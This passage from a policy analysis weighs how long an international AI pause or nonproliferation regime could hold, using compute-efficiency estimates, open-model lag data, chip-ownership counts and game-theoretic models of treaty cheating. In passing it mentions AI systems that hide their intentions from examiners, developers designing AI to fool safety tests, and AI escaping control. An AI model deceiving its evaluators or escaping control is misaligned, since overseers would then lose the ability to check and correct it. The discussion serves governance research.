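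*We're Not Ready* describes how a pause could turn out badly if governments banned only large training runs. Researchers could keep improving their methods and companies could keep adding hardware, so the end of the ban might bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. Matthew Barnett argues that governments would see this jump coming and might extend the pause to avoid it, and that each extension would make the eventual jump larger. On this view, governments can be expected to argue about ending the pause when its end date arrives, but it is hard to predict when they will end it.

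Barnett gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years and had no predictable end. He thought this could happen in three ways. Legislators might write an indefinite ban from the start. They might instead extend a temporary one, as in Germany, where the government announced a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 that became part of a programme to close all its nuclear plants. Or regulators might allow AI in principle but set standards so strict that nobody could meet them. Barnett compared this with nuclear power in the United States, where companies may legally build new plants but total capacity has hardly changed since 1990.

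His range is wide, and he does not derive it from data. The German example shows that a temporary measure can become permanent, but not how often that happens. It is also an awkward comparison, because Germany could close its reactors whatever other countries did, while a country that stopped AI development alone might soon fall behind.

Governments can tie the end of a pause to its purpose by setting conditions for lifting it. Some conditions are easy to meet. Lifland and colleagues, for example, would end their temporary pause once rules for resuming training are ready. A condition about safety is much harder to meet. Barnett doubts that companies could prove a new system safe within decades, or perhaps even centuries, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions from the people examining it. A pause that required such proof would in practice be permanent, even if governments called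 it temporary.

An easier test might let governments resume too early. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition for ending a pause, the pause would have ended with safeguards that the public could quickly defeat. AI companies would also have strong reasons to train systems to pass whatever test the treaty named.

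Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of condition. Under his plan, countries would limit training for five years and set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, social upheaval and AI systems that escape control. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far.

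Five years is close to what Carlsmith thinks governments could enforce. But Finke's plan doesn't ensure that anyone will have made AI safe by then, and a government that wanted to resume could refuse to agree to any conditions. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed contains specific criteria for deciding when it has achieved its purpose and should end, so the designers of a pause would have few models to copy.

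Enforcement is the one limit on a pause's length that negotiators cannot remove. Matthew Barnett compares AI with tax havens, which most governments oppose but which survive because individual countries profit from them. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. As the cost of developing AI fell, inspectors would also have to watch more people. He tentatively concludes that a pause could probably last more than a few decades only under a global police state.

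One reader replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. This seems right, and it makes the argument less frightening, but it doesn't strengthen the case for a long pause. If governments refuse to build the police state, and Barnett is right that nothing less would work, the pause eventually fails. How long it lasted would then depend on how fast costs fell and how much surveillance people would tolerate, unless the treaty's end date came first.

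### Buying time for defences

Nonproliferation could be temporary too. Instead of permanent restrictions, Toner proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this period, people can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Power grid operators could overhaul their computer security. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

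Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. One is better forecasting, so that defenders can start earlier. In April 2025 she thought the buffer for models that can help novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI's tests suggested that its models were close to having that ability. The other is limited nonproliferation, such as keeping a new model's weights private for a while. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she finds that many have only a delay of a year or two in mind. A rule that developers must wait two years before publishing weights would have as definite an end as any pause.

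Whether a delay is useful depends on more than its length. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models decisions about releasing open-weight AI, points out that two equally capable models may call for different release policies. The right policy depends on whether attackers can get a substitute, how many potential victims the defences reach, and how quickly defenders put them in place. If a terrorist can already download a model that is nearly as good, a company that withholds its own mostly delays honest users.

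Anthropic's Mythos shows how short the buffer can be. Anthropic announced the model, which is unusually good at cybersecurity, in April 2026 and gave some companies early access. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that several major companies among them warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. The buffer is meant to let companies learn of such dangers before the public can use the model, as they did here. But if open-weight models are six to eight months behind, as *AI breakout time* estimates, a buffer that opened in April would close between October and December. That may be enough time to repair widely used software, but hardly enough to replace old equipment in thousands of power stations and hospitals.

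Toner admits that the strategy might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, or if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. This is a serious weakness, because nonproliferation leaves the leading developers free to produce new capabilities. Each restriction might last only two years, but governments would have to impose another for each new dangerous model, so the regime would have to continue indefinitely.

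A pause would help here by giving defenders time to deal with existing threats before new ones appeared. Some people also hope to defend against each generation of AI with the next one, for example by using a newer model to find the weaknesses that an older one could exploit. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Under a long pause, however, attackers would eventually have models as good as the defenders', and defenders would lose that advantage.

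The buffer may not help at all against some dangers. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to smarter-than-human AIs that act against people. No vaccine or software patch would make it safe for thousands of groups to own a model that could build such an AI. Nonproliferation of that model would have to last until researchers had solved alignment, and perhaps longer, since careless owners might not use the solution. Matthew Barnett's doubts about proving that AI is safe would then apply to nonproliferation as much as to a pause.

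### A complete stop or selective permission

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that governments would find it easier to enforce a complete stop than rules that allow some AI work and forbid the rest. His proposal goes further than most proposals for a pause because it calls for an international treaty to dismantle the AI chip supply chain. He sets aside how to get countries to sign and asks only which agreement would hold once they had.

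If factories keep making chips, inspectors have to keep accounting for them. If the United States loses a shipment, China has to decide whether to believe it was really lost, and a wrong guess on either side could wreck the agreement or start a war. Inspectors also have to know how the chips they can see are being used. Governments could allow only existing models to run, but people can still make those models more useful by giving them better tools and instructions, or use them to help with AI research. If officials tried to block certain requests, users might split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces.

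The two governments would also have to agree on which new systems were safe enough to permit. Krueger thinks current tests are too unreliable for this, and notes that a developer can design an AI to fool them. Each side would prefer tests that favoured its own systems, and every joint judgement would be another chance for the agreement to break down. This is a strong objection to Carlsmith's approved steps, since each step would require such a judgement.

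Krueger's best argument is that dismantling the chip industry would give other governments more time to respond if one left a treaty. A government that left with its data centres intact could train a more powerful model in months, and could misuse or adapt an existing one in days or even seconds. If it first had to rebuild the chip industry, the others would probably have years to negotiate. Dismantling the industry would also partly answer the frozen-frontier objection. Better algorithms would still reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, but the supply of compute would also be shrinking, at least until the remaining chips wore out or someone built a secret factory.

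The same reasoning counts against nonproliferation, because it consists almost entirely of selective permission. Leading developers may build a dangerous model and approved customers may use it, but everyone else is forbidden to do either. Governments would have to tell the two groups apart for as long as the model was dangerous, and anyone who stole the weights could use them immediately.

The replies to Krueger mostly question his choice of alternatives. David Manheim largely agrees with him but objects in *Treaties, regulations and research can be complements* (2026) that treaties and domestic regulation deal with different problems. He argues that a country can punish fraud committed with AI without a treaty, but can't end a race between great powers through its own laws alone. Krueger answered that he had not meant to set the two against each other. He thinks a stop is probably a precondition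 for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, because once a stop was in place, countries could regulate as they liked without fear of falling behind.

In a comment on Manheim's essay, Ron Bodkin disagrees more deeply. He would require safety cases that become more demanding as AI becomes more dangerous, beginning in places such as California and spreading to other countries. Regulators could start with the few large companies at the frontier and block releases, and eventually training, if the evidence was poor. Bodkin doubts that a pause based on hardware could work, because even MIRI's limit of 16 H100s provides no way to detect a training run split among many small clusters. He also asks how a research ban would separate AI from fields such as computational neuroscience.

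Krueger is probably right that inspectors could enforce a complete stop more easily in its first years, when any large cluster still running would be evidence of a violation. But he leaves out how hard it would be to persuade governments to give up AI services that people already use. Peter Barnett would let existing models keep running partly for this reason, although his plan then needs the monitoring that Krueger distrusts. The case for Bodkin's approach gets stronger over time, because under a long stop secret projects would get closer to the frozen limit every year, with no lawful developer ahead of them. Under Bodkin's approach, regulated companies could stay ahead if their safety cases were good enough to let them continue.

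## Measurements of how fast a capability gets cheaper and spreads

How long a pause or nonproliferation can hold depends on how fast the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. A reasonable middle estimate is that it falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a frontier that has stopped advancing in about a year. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, and tens of thousands of organizations may already own enough.

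### Compute needed to train a given ability

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's team compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a little less than a factor of three each year. The 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly fall by a factor of between about 1.8 and 6.

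Other estimates from the next year or so were similar. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold by a different method, which took the fall in the price of using open models and removed the part due to cheaper chips.

The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

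C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. Estimates of k came from families of models, each trained by one company using the same recipe at different sizes. k averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the results across them ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

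Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how little compute later developers need to match a capability once someone has demonstrated it, which is closer to what inspectors need to know. For each of several levels on an index of ten tests, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year because some rest on only two or three models.

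One critic argued that the high figures came from two models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average dropped to 44. The critic accepted this, but still thought the method overstated the trend because developers increasingly tune new models to do well on tests. The critic's own forecast for the following year still implied a 13-fold fall. Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

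In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed all of this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and tests become too easy within a year or two. One reanalysis suggested the true rate might be up to nine times slower than Ho's 2024 figure. Tenfold is still the best single number for planning, as long as planners also consider other rates.

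### Why a pause might slow the fall

Ho finds it hard to explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between two models of fairly similar design. He thinks better training data accounts for much of it, including data generated by stronger models. In one early case of distillation, developers kept 97 percent of a model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute.

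Another possible explanation is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Extending those curves to 10²³ FLOP gives an efficiency gain of 2.23 times a year. If this explanation is right, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a pause that capped the size of training runs would stop that part even without a research ban.

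The 2.23-fold figure is therefore a plausible rate for a pause, though nobody has measured such a rate. It relies on extrapolating from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out post-training, which researchers could keep improving with modest hardware.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first. The least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on a test of general knowledge fell 50-fold in about two years. Including small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. A violator would still need a great many chips to go well beyond the frontier,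 but could reach last year's abilities mainly by waiting for the compute requirement to fall.

### The price of compute

Chips also get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, which halves the price of a given amount of compute roughly every 20 months. This is a long-run average, and a chip shortage could keep prices from falling for a few years.

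The two trends multiply, so if a model costs $500 million in compute today and the compute needed halves every eight months, matching it in three years would cost about $6.5 million. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, matching it would cost about $150,000, and if it fell 2.23-fold a year, about $13 million. These estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, whose costs don't fall at the same rate.

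Staying at the frontier, by contrast, is getting more expensive, and very few organizations can afford it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

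Using a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per unit of text for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The price of a given level of performance on some tests fell far faster, but those drops also reflect competition between sellers.

### How soon everyone else gets the ability

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how soon an ability spreads when no law prevents it.

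Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many tests. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

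The real gap between open and closed models is probably longer, because developers of open models seem to tune them harder for public tests and closed companies sometimes hold back their best systems. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

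Britain's government AI institute estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open model at the time, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

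All these figures describe what developers choose to publish during a race. A nonproliferation rule that banned publication would lengthen the lag until someone leaked a model or trained an equivalent. A pause would affect the lag differently. Developers of open models would no longer get a stronger model to learn from every few months, but the closed frontier would also stop advancing.

Capabilities take a little longer to reach a single consumer machine. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the frontier with the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500. The small models were 6.3 to 7.4 months behind on three measures of test performance and 12.4 months behind in users' ratings. These were separate models with similar scores, not the original frontier models made to fit on the card. Epoch AI assumed heavily compressed weights and fairly short conversations.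 Long chains of reasoning need more memory, and small models are more often tuned for particular tests, so in practice the lag may well exceed a year.

A more recent forecast suggests that it does. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a gaming card would run something as capable as the open model GLM-5.2 by late 2027. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so if Osman is right, its abilities will take about 20 months to reach a gaming card. His forecast is one practitioner's guess, though he calls it conservative, and it roughly agrees with Toner's "couple of years".

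### How long a smaller developer needs to catch up

Suppose a pause freezes the frontier, and a developer with less compute keeps improving its methods. The time it needs to catch up is:

years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

If the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, a developer with 10 percent of the leader's compute must wait 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to reach it. One with 1 percent must wait twice as long. The table shows the wait at other rates.

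| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Months to catch up with 10% of the leader's compute | Months with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed effect of a strict research ban | 68 | 136 |
| 2.23-fold | Small experiments extended to large runs | 34 | 69 |
| 2.83-fold | Halving every eight months, close to the 2024 study | 27 | 53 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 | 31 |
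| 10-fold | Epoch AI, February 2026 | 12 | 24 |
| 20-fold | Scher | 9 | 18 |

A developer with 1 percent of the leader's compute would therefore catch up before a five-year pause ended at every rate except the two slowest. If a research ban held the fall in the compute needed for a given capability to 1.5-fold a year, even a developer with 10 percent would need more than five years. The research ban thus matters more to the length of a pause than the share of chips that inspectors fail to find. At 1.5-fold a year, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute would need about 20 months longer to catch up than one with a tenth. If the yearly fall were tenfold instead of 1.5-fold, the developer with a tenth would catch up 56 months sooner.

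The formula assumes that the follower's methods are as good as anyone's, but they may not be. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others. A secret project that was a tenth as efficient as the leader would need another 27 months at the eight-month halving rate, or another 12 months at the tenfold-a-year rate. Secrecy would probably widen this gap, because the project's researchers could not openly recruit or exchange ideas.

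Recent releases suggest that catching up can also be much quicker. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used roughly 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, according to Epoch AI's data. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index with about 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, or 9 percent as much. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a reduction that large would have taken a little over a year. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have benefited from other companies' models or from tuning for tests. Still, if people could use the leading models during a pause, a secret project could use the same shortcuts to match those models, though not to surpass them.

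A violator has to go past the frontier to break a pause. If dangerous AI needed ten times as much compute as today's best model, a violator that had reached the frontier would need another year at a tenfold yearly fall in compute requirements, or another 27 months at the older rate. Nonproliferation has no such margin if the best existing model is already dangerous, because anyone who matches it has defeated the rule.

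### How many organizations could train a forbidden model

About five companies can train frontier models today. In May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had models above 155 on Epoch AI's index, and xAI had carried out the largest known training run. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai followed at about 150.

In a paper first published in 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of better methods. The "access effect" lets more actors reach a given level of capability, and the "performance effect" lets each actor do more with the compute it has. The performance effect normally keeps the biggest investors ahead. A pause forbids them to use it, while the access effect continues for everyone else.

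No public register lists who owns AI chips, so any count of the organizations that could do a given training run in later years is rough. The estimates below start with the 100,000 H100s that could do a run the size of Grok 4's in about 145 days, and reduce that number as methods improve. They also rest on the assumption that a tenth of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 belongs to organizations that each own about as many chips as the run requires.

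| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today | In one year | In three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 100,000 chips, 15 organizations | 45,000 chips, 35 organizations | 9,000 chips, 170 organizations | 1,800 chips, 800 organizations |
| 2.83-fold | 100,000 chips, 15 organizations | 35,000 chips, 40 organizations | 4,400 chips, 340 organizations | 550 chips, 2,700 organizations |
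| 10-fold | 100,000 chips, 15 organizations | 10,000 chips, 150 organizations | 100 chips, 15,000 organizations | 1 chip, anyone who owns one |

The assumption gives 15 organizations today, three times the number of companies that train at the frontier. That is about right for a count of hardware alone, since some cloud companies own huge numbers of chips without training leading models. Most owners of a few hundred chips would also lack the staff and data for a serious attempt, so the later counts are better estimates of how many places inspectors would have to rule out than of how many likely violators there would be.

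These estimates are also very uncertain. With Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, a violator in three years might need anywhere from 12,500 chips to less than one. The figures at the bottom right of the table probably reflect the limits of extrapolation more than what will be possible in 2031, because nobody knows whether a single chip could ever train such a model in five months. And if developers have already carried out undisclosed runs five times larger than Grok 4's, every date comes later, by about 19 months if the number of chips needed halves every eight months, or by about eight months if it falls tenfold a year.

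The table holds the supply of chips constant, which is roughly what a pause with strict hardware controls would aim for. Under nonproliferation, the supply would keep growing. The world's AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers, and shipments of Google's chips by one supplier, Broadcom, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter. Three more years of 2.6-fold growth would multiply capacity almost 18 times. If ownership stayed as spread out as it is now, the number of organizations able to train a given model would grow by the same factor, on top of the figures in the table.

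### How many could run a copy

Someone who steals or downloads a finished model skips all of this. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few.

The number of chips needed to run a model depends mostly on memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Compressed to about half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes. That fills 19 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a working system needs slightly more. At 2025 prices, 20 H100s cost about $625,000. A model with a trillion parameters would fit on eight, and MIRI's treaty would let anyone own up to 16 without registering them.

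Under the same assumption about ownership, around 75,000 organizations have enough chips to run a copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, while 15 have enough to train a model like Grok 4. Many others could rent the hardware. Running a copy doesn't require waiting for methods to improve, so if the weights of a dangerous model appeared online, the number of possible violators could rise from a handful to tens of thousands within days.

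The same comparison shows how much a missed chip matters under each rule. Plan A's inspectors might miss roughly 225,000 H100-equivalents. If a violator could somehow gather them all, they would be enough for two simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. If they stayed scattered, they could run about 11,000 copies of a model like Kimi K3.

A single copy on 20 chips is enough for some kinds of harm, such as writing attacks on software or advising someone who wants to make a pathogen. It is much less useful for automating AI research, where a project would want thousands of copies working at once. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a lot of computation during use, violators may need large clusters that inspectors already watch. That protection is weakening too, because each chip can now do more of the work of running AI agents than it could a year earlier. The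 world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

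## Formal models of cheating and deterrence

A country that could break a pause and catch up within a year may still choose not to if it expects others to find out and respond in time. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that expectation is enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses it to work out how long two rival countries could voluntarily keep up a pause. In Gan's main example, they plan to pause for 36 months, but by month 19 the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth to them.

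### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Gan's leader is six months ahead of the follower, which improves its AI in two ways. It does its own research, which adds capability at a speed a, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion would include published methods, stolen secrets and distillation, and it closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G and the leader stops, the gap therefore shrinks each month by

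a + δG

Diffusion is fast while the follower has a lot to learn and fades as it draws level, so the follower must cover the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

G₀ is the gap on the day the leader stops, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of the speed of diffusion to the speed of the follower's own research on that day. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132, for example, the follower needs ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months. A follower that had kept pace through its own research alone would close a six-month gap in six months.

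The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In the full model, research speeds up as compute grows and AIs help with the work. To match those two numbers, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured.

Halving the rate of diffusion would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would raise it only to 13.3. Protecting secrets is usually a nonproliferation measure, but at the start of a pause it would gain the leader more time than slowing the growth of its rival's hardware would.

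### When cheating stops paying

In Gan's agreement, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each country's payoff, in arbitrary units, depends on what both of them do:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The country cheats and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| The country waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs follow from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them wins outright. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, from a mutual pause, and a country that cheats successfully gets 0.8 × (1 + 4)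 − 0.8, or 3.2.

Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if neither advanced.

Inspections turn cheating into a gamble. Suppose inspectors discover an ongoing violation at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has a response window of w months. The chance that they discover it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes its own development, which leaves the cheater with the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't discover it in time, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying pays at least as well as cheating if

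2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Here 2.2 is how much better successful cheating is than racing, and 1.5 is how much better cooperation is than racing. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need to deter a breakout. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. In this example, an agreement is therefore possible only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

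The pause begins with a window of 12 months, so a detection rate of 0.032 violations a month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to detect a violation and would have only a 32 percent chance of detecting it within the window. A government that calculates as Gan assumes would still be deterred, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

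The threat to resume development also has to be credible. It is in this example, because a country's payoff is 1.0 if it races and only 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to cheat.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that doubling the speed of research takes four times as much compute, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The gap between their AIs stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later can close it faster.

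| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement can't last. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but paying for them would leave each country with less than the payoff of 1.0 it would get from racing.

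A treaty could also fail if it never tightened its inspections. Suppose the follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors noticed ten months later. They would have met a standard that suited the original 12-month window, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the inspectors noticed.

Halving the cost of monitoring helps a great deal, because cooperation then remains possible until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start, because the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and have only 12.

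The countries also need to respond quickly once they discover a violation. If the leader takes two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Such a delay could be a problem for chips with built-in limits on forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that one side might secretly develop a way around the limits, then build a lead while the other is still trying to unlock its own chips.

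The agreement would last longer if the follower did as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe by 32 percent. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the example, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and keeps the agreement going until month 25.5.

A cheater can get ahead sooner when the rivals are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader would erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months, so an agreement would be impossible at the baseline cost of monitoring but possible at half that cost. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a cheater would be ahead as soon as it started cheating. No agreement could then hold if a six-month lead were decisive, but one could last until month 12.4 if it took a 12-month lead.

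### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the dates as boundaries for the stated inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the numbers for the value of strategic control, the cost of monitoring and the chances of catastrophe, and modest changes to them can shift the dates. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would end at month 10.8. Gan also assumes that the leader would always need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If that time shrank as compute grew, the agreement would end at month 12.4.

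Greater danger doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to keep. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, which is a higher risk than the payoffs use. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to race wouldn't be credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

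Gan also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. But in the same model, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

The shrinking window is a more dependable result than any of the dates, but it requires the violator's research capacity to keep growing. If that capacity stayed constant, catching up would take about 15 months throughout the pause, longer than the original 12 because that figure assumes the follower's capacity grows while it catches up. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end at month 10.9. A freeze on chips would therefore make the agreement last longer, although secret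 chips and better methods would probably still shorten the window slowly. This supports MIRI's and Krueger's emphasis on restricting hardware. A pause that let data centres keep growing would be hard to sustain for the five years envisaged in Plan A.

### Whether rivals would want to cheat

Gan starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would advance unless something deterred it. Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less hostile. Suppose a government believes the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the government has good reason to rush too, because its own attempt seems safer and would leave it in charge if people survived. But if the rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. The government might then prefer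 to wait even if nobody could punish it for rushing.

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Each player wants to cooperate if the others will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the same situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

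Carlsmith's numbers produce a stag hunt only if a government places enough value on a world in which it shares power. If extinction is worth 0 and a world that the government leads is worth 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5 and a mutual pause is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. Waiting is therefore better only if the government values a shared world at more than about 0.56. The game is a stag hunt for a government that would be fairly content with an equal partnership, but a prisoner's dilemma for one that regards anything short of dominance as close to defeat.

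Carlsmith acknowledges that governments may also have false beliefs. A government that doesn't believe in the risk of extinction may rush no matter what its rival does, and may not want an agreement at all. But he thinks assuming the worst is a mistake, because a government that is certain its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat too.

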